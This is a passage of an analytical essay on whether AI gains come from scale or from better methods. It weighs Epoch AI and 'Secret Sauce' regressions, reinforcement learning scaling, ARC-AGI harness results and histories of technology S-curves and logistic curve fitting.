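The index can't show what drove the gains. The most expensive version of GPT-5.5 scored 161.7, compared with 158.6 for the most expensive version of GPT-5.4 seven weeks earlier. The 90% confidence intervals overlap, and although a larger training run might explain the difference, so might several other things.

### When progress sped up

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though it warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. The acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but it appears to start five months before the release of o1-preview, so either the date is imprecise or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

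Another analysis by Epoch AI separates models with a reasoning stage from those without one. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without a reasoning stage. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the reasoning stage. The series of record-setting non-reasoning models ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025 because companies then put their best work into reasoning models, and nobody knows how much non-reasoning models would have improved with the same effort.

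Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration on four measures and found it on three: the index, a combination of mathematics tests, and the length of task that a model can complete. On those three, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This may be because it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions that recent reinforcement learning has focused on. There was also little data from before the change, which may have made an acceleration harder to detect.

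The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can easily check answers and developers have concentrated their efforts. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence if the definition of AGI covers most cognitive tasks.

### The "Secret Sauce" study

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) made the most systematic attempt to measure how much each factor contributed to the gains, in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They left out reasoning models because they had no data on test-time compute.

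Their regression predicts a model's score from its training compute, its period of release and its developer. The period accounts for methods that spread through the whole field, and the developer accounts for a company's own techniques, its "secret sauce". Any remaining difference in score is specific to the model. The score is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, with an adjustment for lucky guesses. Using ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would take a model from 50% to about 69%, or from 80% to about 90%.

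Methods matter a great deal away from the frontier. Field-wide progress over the period had the same effect as using 7.5 times more compute. The most efficient company needed about 60 times less compute than a typical small developer, and models from a single company could differ in compute efficiency by a factor of more than 40. Among the main developers, the compute needed to score about 15% fell 50-fold. The 50-fold figure overstates the efficiency of small models. Nvidia made the model at the end of that comparison, Minitron 4B, by cutting down a larger model and training it to imitate the original, and the calculation leaves out the compute used to make the original.

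At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance to compute. They compare Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, with GPT-4.5, the best in the last. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed +2.9, field-wide progress +0.7 and the developer +0.3, while the model-specific remainder was −1.3. Taken literally, these figures mean that compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement and that GPT-4.5 was a strangely inefficient model.

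A simpler explanation is that the compute figure for GPT-4.5 is too high. The study uses about 4 × 10^27 operations, from a website that publishes its own estimates. Transformer's article implies about 10^25 for GPT-4, and tmychow puts GPT-4.5 at ten times that, or about 10^26. If that is right and the rest of the regression stays the same, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to about 1.7, or roughly two-thirds of the improvement, and the strange inefficiency disappears.

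Mertens and colleagues knew that these estimates were doubtful and repeated the analysis without them. DeepSeek V3 then became the best model of the last period, and compute was still the largest contributor, at 1.5. But this figure also seems too high. They calculate training compute as six times parameters times tokens, and their result for V3, about 6 × 10^25 operations, seems to count all 671 billion parameters. V3 is a mixture of experts that uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so its training took about 3 × 10^24 operations. That is only about four times the compute of Llama 2 70B, yet V3 scored 73.2% and Llama 30.2%. With this correction, compute would contribute about 0.5, less than field-wide progress. This is only a rough indication, because correcting every mixture-of-experts model in the data would also change the coefficients. Still, the claim that compute explains 80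 to 90% of frontier performance looks fragile.

### Why the correlation can't answer the question

Even with perfect data, the regression wouldn't show how well an unchanged method would have done, because it assumes that a better method multiplies the value of compute by the same factor at every scale. If some methods help more at large scale, as the transformer did compared with the LSTM, the regression attributes part of their benefit to compute.

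Mertens and colleagues tested whether the effect of compute changed over time. The estimated effect of a tenfold increase grew from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last. This difference isn't statistically significant, but its standard error is larger than the difference, so the test could easily have missed a real change.

Companies also avoid spending $200 million on a design that failed in small trials, so the largest models tend to have the best methods. Controlling for period and developer removes only part of this bias, since a company may use better techniques in its flagship than in the small models it releases the same month. Whitfill's objection to estimates of algorithmic progress applies here in reverse, because the analysis attributes to compute some gains that came from better methods.

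The study does support the narrower claim that scaling kept working within each generation of methods, because among models from the same period and company, those with more compute generally do better. But every model in the data came after the transformer and most of the discoveries that made large training runs possible. No developer in the data kept the methods of 2022 and used thousands of times more compute.

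### How much more reinforcement learning can buy

Since the older recipe produced no test of that kind, the 2026 recipe may be a better candidate for reaching AGI through scaling alone. It lets developers scale two more things, the compute used for reinforcement learning and the compute used at test time. Toby Ord and Epoch AI disagree about the returns to reinforcement learning.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* starts from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, which plot the model's score on a mathematics competition against test-time compute and against reinforcement learning compute. A hundredfold increase in test-time compute raises the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raises it only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much. A later graph for o3 fits this, with a rise from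 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

Ord combines this with earlier estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute improves performance about as much as a thousandfold increase in test-time compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many powers of ten as test-time compute for the same gain, so matching the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

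Companies could afford such returns because they initially spent very little on reinforcement learning. If it costs 1% as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total training cost by only 9%. Once it costs as much as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A graph from xAI suggests that Grok 4 reached that point in July 2025. In November 2025, Ord concluded that one or two more jumps were possible before cheap growth ended. Companies would then depend on test-time compute for further gains, and they must pay for that every time someone uses the model.

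Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with much of this but considers the 10,000-fold figure unreliable. OpenAI removed the numbers from the axis of the original graph, and Ord based his slopes on a few data points from one company. Epoch AI also cites experiments in which a better reinforcement learning algorithm improved more than twice as fast with compute as a standard one, although at a much smaller scale than o1.

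Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied this systematically in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted S-shaped curves to performance as reinforcement learning compute grew. Some levelling off was expected, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. The more important finding is that different training recipes levelled off at different success rates. Some design choices changed this ceiling, while others mostly changed how much compute was needed to reach it. A poor recipe would therefore never have caught up with a good one, however much compute was added.

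Epoch AI estimates that the price of using a model with a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. In April 2025, one OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Eight months later, another OpenAI model needed about 5 million tokens to reach a similar score, at a third of the cost.

Most of this reply depends on better methods: improved algorithms, more varied training problems, and small models that imitate large ones. The reply is a strong argument against expecting the industry to stall. But if reinforcement learning methods had not improved since o1, the only objections to Ord's conclusion would be that hardware is getting cheaper and that his data is limited.

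The index has kept rising since Ord wrote, from 153.1 in November 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, with no sign of a slowdown. This doesn't refute him, because he allowed for a few more gains and the index doesn't measure what a model costs to run. Companies may also have gone back to larger pre-training runs by then.

### ARC-AGI and methods outside the model

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are designed to measure how well a system learns something new, so that memorised knowledge helps less. In the first two versions, a system is given a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The best entry in the 2025 competition on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the main advance that year was the refinement loop, in which a program proposes a solution to one puzzle, gets feedback and revises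 it. Networks with only 7 million parameters and no pre-training achieved competitive scores. They could do little besides these puzzles, which is well short of AGI, but they are evidence that better methods can replace scale on a narrow task.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple video games without instructions. The player has to work out the goal and the rules, and scores higher for using fewer moves. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, scored 7.8%.

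OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of this failure to the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When the record of the game grew too long, the harness deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized long records instead of deleting parts of them. On the public set of games, the same model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

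In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra took the test under two set-ups. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves its private reasoning and summarises long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
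| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra did better at the "none" effort setting than at maximum effort with the Standard harness. A change outside the model thus improved performance more than a large increase in test-time compute. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

The meaning of these results depends partly on whether the harness counts as part of the method. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in its products, so one can argue that 62.7% understates the model's ability because the Standard harness did not let it do so. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, and that only a shared harness allows a fair comparison between companies. Strands Agents, which makes harness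 software, claims that its product had an even larger effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, raising its score from 30.16% to 99.95%, but the company ran the test itself, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

Harnesses explain only part of the gains. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness. With the Standard harness for both, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of that rise came from a larger training run and how much from new methods. ARC Prize calls the result a step change but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

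### Results from November 2026

Models kept improving after October, but it is even harder to tell from the newer results what caused the gains. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of benchmarks, with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which it had overtaken on that index, came first in a ranking by blind user votes at the end of the month, and Fable 5.2 came eighth, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The ranking of the top models depends on the test, so small differences between them are poor evidence about what drives progress.

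The website Globaia reports that METR also estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. METR was assessing whether AI is speeding up AI research. It used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, including scores for unreleased models, and said that the public had to rely on its judgment more than it would like. If AI is speeding up research, methods may now be changing faster, which would make the contribution of scale even harder to isolate.

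### What the record rules out

Larger pre-training runs, better methods and more compute per answer all contributed to the gains. GPT-4.5 clearly outperformed the smaller non-reasoning models that came before it, so larger pre-training runs had not stopped working by late 2024. But it did not beat o3, which used less training compute, so training compute was not the only factor. Better methods alone don't explain the gains, since reasoning models also need much more compute for every answer.

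It is much harder to say how much each factor contributed. Reinforcement learning, long reasoning and heavier use of test-time compute arrived within a few months of one another, and each makes the others more useful. Companies also use compute to find new methods. Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and the rest to final training runs and serving users. OpenAI's spending on research compute probably rose from about $5 billion that year to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. A company's progress could therefore track its compute budget closely even if every improvement came from a new method.

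To separate these effects, a company would have to train a small and a large base model on the same text, give both the same reinforcement learning, test them with the same harness and test-time compute, and publish the amounts used. It would also have to keep scaling an old recipe after finding a better one, which has no commercial purpose. OpenAI and its competitors may have run parts of this experiment internally, but they haven't published the results.

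## The history of technology: do S-curves hold?

The AI record is short, and developers changed methods and compute at the same time. Many older technologies have already gone from first prototype to replacement, so their histories are a better test of whether technologies improve along S-shaped curves.

### Foster's model

Richard Foster, a McKinsey director, popularised the S-curve among managers with his book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). He plotted the performance of technologies such as artificial hearts and pocket watches against the research effort that firms had put into them. In *Choosing Technology* (2020), Gans, Kearney and colleagues explain the curve's shape by what firms do at each stage. Early effort goes into learning, experiments and failures, so performance barely improves. After the inflection point, firms exploit what they have learned, and each unit of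 research improves performance much more. Returns then fall as the technology nears a physical or architectural limit.

In Foster's model, a successor technology has its own S-curve, which starts below the old technology's curve but has a higher ceiling and later passes it. Suppose the old technology performs at 90 and can never exceed 100, while the new one performs at 30 but could reach 300. More research on the old technology can add at most 10 points, but a manager who compares the two today would see the old one ahead, 90 to 30.

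Foster thought established firms react too late because the usual warning signs come late. The old technology sells best near its limit, because it is then the best product on the market. Firms also tend to measure progress per year rather than per unit of effort, so a growing research budget can hide falling returns. By the time sales drop, the new technology is on the steep part of its curve, and the firm selling it has years of experience that the established firm lacks. In one of Foster's cases, DuPont kept improving nylon cord for tyres while Celanese won the market with polyester.

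His remedy was to estimate a technology's limit and work out how much room for improvement remains. That only works if engineers can recognise the limit before they reach it.

### Disk drives

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School examined this question in a two-part 1992 paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve*. He used the history of computer disk drives, whose makers improved both the components and the overall design.

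Christensen found S-curves for components, but they flattened at different levels in different firms. For example, makers of heads, the parts that read and write data, were moving from ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, to thin-film heads, which they manufactured much like computer chips. Some firms decided that ferrite was near its limit and switched early. Others kept using ferrite and stored data far more densely than the early switchers had thought possible. Christensen concluded that a forecast that a technology was maturing could cause a lack of progress rather than result from it, because a firm that expects a plateau moves its engineers elsewhere. The firms that switched early gained no strategic advantage over those that kept improving the old component.

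For whole drives, the problem was choosing what to measure on the vertical axis. Disks shrank over successive designs from 14 inches to 8, 5.25 and 3.5. According to Christensen's later book *The Innovator's Dilemma*, a typical 8-inch drive in 1981 held 60 megabytes and cost $50 per megabyte, while a 5.25-inch drive held 10 megabytes and cost $200 per megabyte. Minicomputer makers had no reason to want the smaller drive, but desktop computer makers wanted it because it was light and its total price was lower. Its capacity then grew until it was good enough for minicomputers too. A graph of capacity alone would have shown the smaller drive as inferior and left out the reasons people bought it.

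*Explaining the Attacker's Advantage* (Christensen and Rosenbloom, 2014) changes Foster's account of why established firms lose. It found that established firms led even in radical new technologies when those technologies served their existing customers, but new firms led when the first buyers were in a different market. When established firms lost, they had therefore often misjudged customers rather than the limits of a technology.

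However, disk drives are only one industry. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* points out that Christensen's theory rests mainly on disk drives from the 1970s and 1980s, that researchers have seldom tested it, and that the few published quantitative tests don't confirm it. His finding about components needs less support from other industries, because a few firms that pass a supposed limit are enough to show the limit was wrong.

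Gans and colleagues treat the S-curve as a range of possible outcomes, one of which a firm selects through its strategy. They compare two electric car companies that both relied on lithium-ion batteries. Better Place built battery-swapping stations to get the most out of the batteries of the time. It sold fewer than 1,500 cars and went into liquidation in 2013, after investors had put in over a billion dollars. Tesla started with an expensive sports car and kept working on the batteries, whose cost fell by 90% between 2010 and 2018. Gans and colleagues conclude that strategy, rather than physics, limits long-term performance. Two companies and a deliberately simple mathematical model are too little evidence for that conclusion, and physics clearly does limit some technologies, such as the propeller.

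### Steps instead of one curve

Two marketing researchers, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis, tested the S-curve on many technologies. *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution* (Sood and Tellis, 2004) examines 23, and their 2005 article *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* covers 14 in computer memory, monitors, printers and data transfer. For each technology, they recorded the best performance of any product on sale each year. If Foster was right, each technology's performance should follow a single S-curve that starts below its predecessor's curve and crosses it once.

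The 2005 article rejects this pattern. Performance typically stayed flat for long periods and then jumped. The performance curves of some rival technologies crossed more than once, and others never crossed. Sood and Tellis also objected that earlier support for the S-curve was partly circular, because if a researcher treats every large jump as a new technology, each technology will seem to level off.

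The performance curves of two monitor technologies crossed more than once. Liquid crystal displays (LCDs) first surpassed cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996. Sony kept investing in tubes, which regained the lead for a few years before LCDs passed them for good in 2001. A manager who treated the first crossing as final would have picked the eventual winner but missed the years when tubes led again.

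Sood, James and colleagues turned the staircase pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012). The model estimates the size of a technology's next improvement and when it will arrive, based on that technology's past and the typical behaviour of the other technologies. They compared it with eight alternatives on 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting and car batteries. They withheld the most recent five years of data and used each model to predict them. The table gives the median error for some of the models in natural logarithms, so 0.20 means a forecast was off by about 22%.

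| Forecasting model | Error from past performance only | Error with added information |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | 0.24 | not applicable |
| Logistic S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass S-curve | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz S-curve | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Exponential growth | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The added information included the year when a technology entered the market and its number of competitors. Step And Wait did best on this measure, but assuming that a technology would stay where it was ("no change") beat all three S-curves and exponential growth. When Sood and colleagues measured errors as a percentage of the (logarithmic) performance level, "no change" had an error of 6%, slightly lower than the 7% for Step And Wait with the added information.

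Technologies do improve, but the model's predicted wait between steps has a median of about four and a half years across the 25 technologies, so a five-year test often contains only one step. A forecast of "no change" would presumably do badly over twenty years. The steps also depend partly on how Sood and colleagues defined performance. A product on sale has a fixed specification until a better one replaces it, so a record of the best product will have steps even if laboratories make steady progress.

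The test also can't refute Foster's original claim, because it tracks performance over time and includes no data on research spending. It does show that fitting an S-curve to past performance is a poor way to forecast the next few years. Flat periods are also weak evidence of a ceiling, since many ended in a jump. Some jumps were far outside what any model predicted. For LEDs, every model for which Sood and colleagues report results by technology had an error of at least 1.13, meaning its predictions were off by a factor of three or more.

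### Steady exponential improvement

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found a much smoother pattern. They collected the inflation-adjusted cost of producing one unit for 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to aluminium and beer. Each series covered 10 to 39 years. For successive past dates, they fitted six proposed laws to the data available up to then and checked the forecasts against later costs.

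Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, did best. It states that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. Moore's law, in the general form that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, came close behind. Most technologies in the data, not just computing, improved roughly exponentially and differed mainly in speed.

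Wright's law and Moore's law performed alike because production also grew exponentially. Suppose cumulative production doubles every three years and cost halves every ten. Cost then falls about 19% with each doubling of production, and both laws fit the data equally well. Their predictions differ only when the growth rate of production changes. If production started doubling every six years instead, Wright's law would predict that cost halves every twenty years, while Moore's law would still predict every ten. Nagy and colleagues had almost no such cases, so they couldn't test which law holds when growth slows.

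None of the six laws is S-shaped. Gans and colleagues cite this work as evidence that one can measure S-curves, but it shows that exponential curves forecast costs fairly well and leaves open whether S-curves would have done better. The forecasts also quickly became less certain the further ahead they looked. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues predicted that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

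Part of the contrast with Sood and Tellis comes from what each team measured. The best product's resolution can stay the same for five years while manufacturers learn to make that product more cheaply. The contrast also comes partly from what counts as one technology.

### Chains of S-curves

A series of S-curves can look like an exponential. In a hypothetical field, a new method appears every ten years. The first has a performance ceiling of 10, the next 100 and the next 1,000, and each takes a few years to rise from almost nothing to its ceiling. The methods reach half their ceilings in years 10, 20 and 30, so the best performance in those years is 5, 50 and 500. Someone who measures the field every ten years sees perfect exponential growth, although every method has flattened or soon will.

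The exponential trend continues only if new methods keep arriving on schedule, each with a proportionally higher ceiling. If nobody invents a fourth method, the best performance stops just below 1,000, and nobody could have predicted that from the smooth trend of the previous thirty years. Extrapolating the trend of a whole field therefore means predicting further inventions. Whether scale alone can lead to AGI is a question about one curve in such a chain, so even a very regular trend across all of AI isn't enough to answer it.

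Aircraft speed is an example with only a few curves. In 1939 a German Messerschmitt with a piston engine and propeller set a world record of 755 kilometres per hour. No piston aircraft beat it until 1969, and the new record was only 777. Jets went much faster, with a British jet reaching about 975 kilometres per hour in 1945 and an American SR-71 about 3,530 in 1976. The SR-71's record for piloted jets still stands, so the chain of curves as a whole has flattened too.

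Transistor density has improved for longer. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* lists the number of transistors per chip among the electronic measures that improved rapidly for decades. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had about 190 transistors per square millimetre. Apple's M1, from 2020, had about 134 million, equivalent to doubling every two and a half years. Engineers achieved this by repeatedly changing their methods. They printed chip patterns with light of ever shorter wavelengths, from 436 nanometres to 13.5, and built upright transistors when flat ones leaked too much current.

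Forecasts that a technology was near its limit were often wrong. In 1995 the economist Rebecca Henderson described how experts had repeatedly mispredicted the limit of optical lithography, the use of light to print chip patterns. They had assumed that lenses and other components would keep performing as they did then, but those components improved. As Christensen found in a different industry, an apparent limit of a whole technology can be a limit of one replaceable part.

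### The turbojet

Engineers sometimes know that a limit is coming. The historian Edward Constant made the best-known argument for this in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980). In the 1930s the propeller was still improving and the jet engine was worse by almost any practical measure, yet a few engineers in Britain and Germany staked their careers on the jet. Constant called their reason a "presumptive anomaly", which occurs when the existing technology has not failed, but science implies that it will fail under future conditions or that a radically different one would do much better.

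The anomaly in this case was the speed of sound. A propeller's tip moves forward with the aircraft while also moving in a circle. The tip of a three-metre propeller that turns 1,400 times a minute moves at about 220 metres per second from rotation alone. If the aircraft flies at 200 metres per second (720 kilometres per hour), the tip's combined speed is √(220² + 200²), or about 297 metres per second. At an altitude of ten kilometres, sound travels at about 300 metres per second. Close to that speed, shock waves form on the blades and the propeller wastes more and more of the engine's power, so a stronger engine helps less and less. Aerodynamic theory also suggested that designers could make the compressors and turbines inside a jet far more efficient than existing ones.

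The case against the jet was also correct for the aircraft of its day. In 1923 Edgar Buckingham of the US Bureau of Standards calculated that at about 400 kilometres per hour a jet would burn roughly four times as much fuel as a propeller engine. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, was thinking about much higher speeds, where a jet wastes less energy. He applied for a patent in 1930, failed to interest the Air Ministry, and let the patent lapse in 1935 because he couldn't afford the renewal fee. His first engine ran in 1937. A German aircraft with an engine by Hans von Ohain made the first turbojet flight in August 1939, four months after the Messerschmitt's record.

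The jet engine is the strongest historical case for judging a method by what it could become, because Whittle and von Ohain could explain why propellers would fail, at roughly what speed, and why jets would not fail for the same reason. AI methods that started out behind their rivals and later caught up, such as the vision transformer, had weaker arguments of this kind.

Even so, Constant chose a case whose outcome he knew. General Motors also backed a technology for its potential when it spent over a billion dollars on hydrogen fuel cells for cars. As Sood and colleagues recount, lithium-ion batteries pulled ahead in the 2000s, and GM did not launch a car with such a battery until December 2010. A count of all the engineers who backed an inferior technology on theoretical grounds would be more useful than any single case, but nobody seems to have made one.

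### Old technologies under threat

An established technology may also improve because a successor threatens it. Historians call this the sailing ship effect, after the claim that shipbuilders improved sailing ships fastest when steamships began to compete with them. Another common example is gas lighting, which became much more efficient with the gas mantle in the 1880s, soon after Edison's electric lamp. If the effect is general, successors will take longer to replace older technologies than a comparison of the two curves suggests, and an old technology that has plateaued may start improving again just when people have stopped expecting it to.

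The original example is doubtful. Sandro Mendonça re-examined sailing ships in 2013 and argued that much of their modernisation came before steam was a serious competitor on their routes. Builders had other reasons to improve them, such as growing trade and cheaper iron, so the improvements weren't necessarily a response to steam. The management scholar John Howells had already reviewed the usual cases in 2002 and questioned whether the effect exists as a distinct phenomenon.

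Technologies sometimes regain a lead they have lost. Cathode-ray tubes did so against LCDs, and *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) describes how gas-discharge lamps did so in lighting after almost 20 years of stagnation. But the 2012 data on 25 technologies doesn't support a general sailing ship effect. As the number of competing technologies in a market rose, improvements became smaller and less frequent. One explanation is that rivals divide a limited supply of money and researchers. The finding is a correlation from six markets, so it can't rule out the effect in particular cases. It fits Christensen's observation that an old technology can stagnate because its engineers have left to work on the new one.

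### What carries over to AI

Engineers could predict the propeller's limit because they understood the physics of air. Researchers have no comparable theory for the abilities of language models. The floor in the scaling formula applies only to prediction error, and a ceiling is notoriously hard to locate from performance data alone. The closest counterpart to Whittle's reasoning is the objection that scale can't give a frozen model continual learning. This objection rests on a mechanism, not the shape of a curve. But the limit it describes is less decisive than the speed of sound was for propellers, because a system might store what it learns outside its parameters.

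Christensen's research on disk drives is a reason to be cautious about apparent plateaus in AI. If companies believe that larger pre-training runs are no longer worthwhile, they will move their researchers and chips to other work, and progress in pre-training will stall whether or not they were right. GPT-4.5 may have prompted such a shift for a while.

The choice of performance measure can create or remove an S-curve. The clock speed of Intel's processors rose from 0.74 megahertz in 1971 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a 5,000-fold increase, and then by only about 60% over the next two decades. Transistor density kept growing exponentially over much of that later period, so chips in 2010 seemed to have reached a ceiling by one measure but not by the other. In AI, a test score that can't exceed 100% has to flatten even if the ability it measures keeps growing, while the length of task a model can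 complete has no built-in maximum. A flat curve on one test is therefore weak evidence about general intelligence, which covers many abilities.

Most of these histories also come from technologies that survived long enough to leave a record. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if it had at least ten years of unbroken data on cost and production. Ideas that stalled in the laboratory are missing, so the data makes steady improvement look more common than it is. Very few of the included technologies had shrinking production, so the data also shows little about what happens when inputs stop growing. This matters for AI because the industry can't multiply its spending on compute indefinitely. Accounts of disruption have the opposite bias, since writers choose technologies that a successor has already replaced.

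Even if progress from more data and compute follows an S-curve, it could level off before or after reaching AGI. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew non-stop across the Atlantic with piston engines and propellers. Propellers had limits that later engines would overcome, but the crossing was within those limits. Supersonic flight was not. No propeller aircraft has ever exceeded the speed of sound in level flight, and the first aircraft to do so, in 1947, used a rocket engine. More data and compute could likewise reach AGI despite diminishing returns, unless AGI, like supersonic flight, requires a different method.

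## Curve fitting: can a slowdown be seen before it comes?

Without a theory that locates the ceiling for language models, forecasters look for signs of it in the record of past performance. They usually do this by fitting a logistic curve, the simplest kind of S-curve. If x is the current level of performance and K is the ceiling, x grows at the rate

r(1 − x/K)

where r is the growth rate at the very start. While x is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. At the inflection point, x is half of K and the growth rate is half of r.

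Suppose a measure of AI ability doubles every 4 months at the start. The formula then gives these values as it approaches its ceiling:

| Share of the ceiling | Doubling time at the current growth rate | Inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.04 months | in 27 months |
| 10% | 4.4 months | in 13 months |
| 25% | 5.3 months | in 6 months |
| 50% | 8 months | now |
| 90% | 40 months | 13 months ago |

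At 10% of the ceiling, the doubling time has grown by only about two weeks, yet the inflection point is about a year away.

Early data therefore barely constrain the ceiling. Suppose the measure now stands at 10 hours, and one forecaster puts the ceiling at 100 hours while another puts it at 1,000. With the same r, the first curve gives 1.37 hours for a year ago and the second gives 1.26, a difference of 9%. Two years from now, the curves reach 88 hours and 393 hours. Past measurements would have to be accurate to a few per cent to distinguish the two curves, and the forecasters could shrink even that gap by choosing slightly different values of r.

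A slowdown is also hard to see while it is happening. If someone extrapolated the growth rate measured at 10% of the ceiling, the actual value at the inflection point would be only 31% below the forecast. Six months later it would be about 60% below, and the slowdown would be much clearer.

### How much of the curve one has to see

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, ran about 35,000 fits on simulated data to test how well a ceiling can be estimated from part of a curve. Their rule of thumb is that data covering at least half of the curve, with each point accurate to within 10%, give the ceiling to within 20% at 90% confidence. The first half of a logistic curve ends at the inflection point, so even with good data the ceiling can be estimated this accurately only around when growth stops speeding up.

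Fitted logistic curves also tend to level off too early and too low. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007), which draws on 22 years of fitting such curves, warns that fitting programs make the curve flatten as early and as low as the data allow, and that noise makes this worse. To compensate, Modis fits the curve with several different weightings of the data and keeps the highest ceiling. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later, though this was within the error he expected. Modis also thinks forecasters should use a logistic curve only if they have a good reason to expect one, such as something that multiplies while competing for a limited resource, or if the data already cover a large part of the curve.

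An epidemic meets the first condition, because each case causes others and the number of people is finite. In *Predictability* (2020), Castro, Ares and colleagues fitted a model of an epidemic under lockdown to Spanish COVID-19 data up to 29 March 2020, when active cases were still rising. The curve had already begun to bend, but in their model a lockdown bends the curve whether it stops the epidemic or only slows its exponential growth. The fit gave a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak. Cases peaked around 18 April, perhaps partly because the government tightened the lockdown on 30 March.

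Castro and colleagues then repeated the exercise with error-free simulated data. The range of possible futures was still very wide, although the fit got the direction right, giving only a 3% chance of control to an epidemic they had simulated as uncontrolled. Accurate data help, but they don't make the size of a future peak predictable. The Spanish case also illustrates that a trend that bends may be settling into slower exponential growth rather than approaching a ceiling, a possibility people often leave out of arguments about AI.

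Forecasts improve soon after a turning point. In data from the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* could detect three turning points 10, 5 and 7 days after they happened. For Zika in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that estimates of the final number of cases stabilized once the data extended slightly past the turning point. Health authorities count cases every day, but developers release only a few record-setting AI models a year, so the equivalent delay for AI would probably last months.

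### Tests with a maximum score

Some AI measures have a known ceiling, such as the maximum score on an exam. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute triples a model's odds of answering correctly. A model that starts at 50% will then score 75%, 90% and 96%. The gains shrink from 25 points to 15 and then 6, even though each increase in compute still triples the odds.

In the essay *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) concludes from a curve of this kind that "scale alone is no longer the path to AGI". He plots scores on MMLU-Pro against training compute and fits a sigmoid that levels off near 95%. He uses a score of 90% as a stand-in for AGI, which the curve reaches at about 10^25 operations. The next five points take more than five times as much compute. Successive tenfold increases in compute add about 12 points, then 3, then less than 1.

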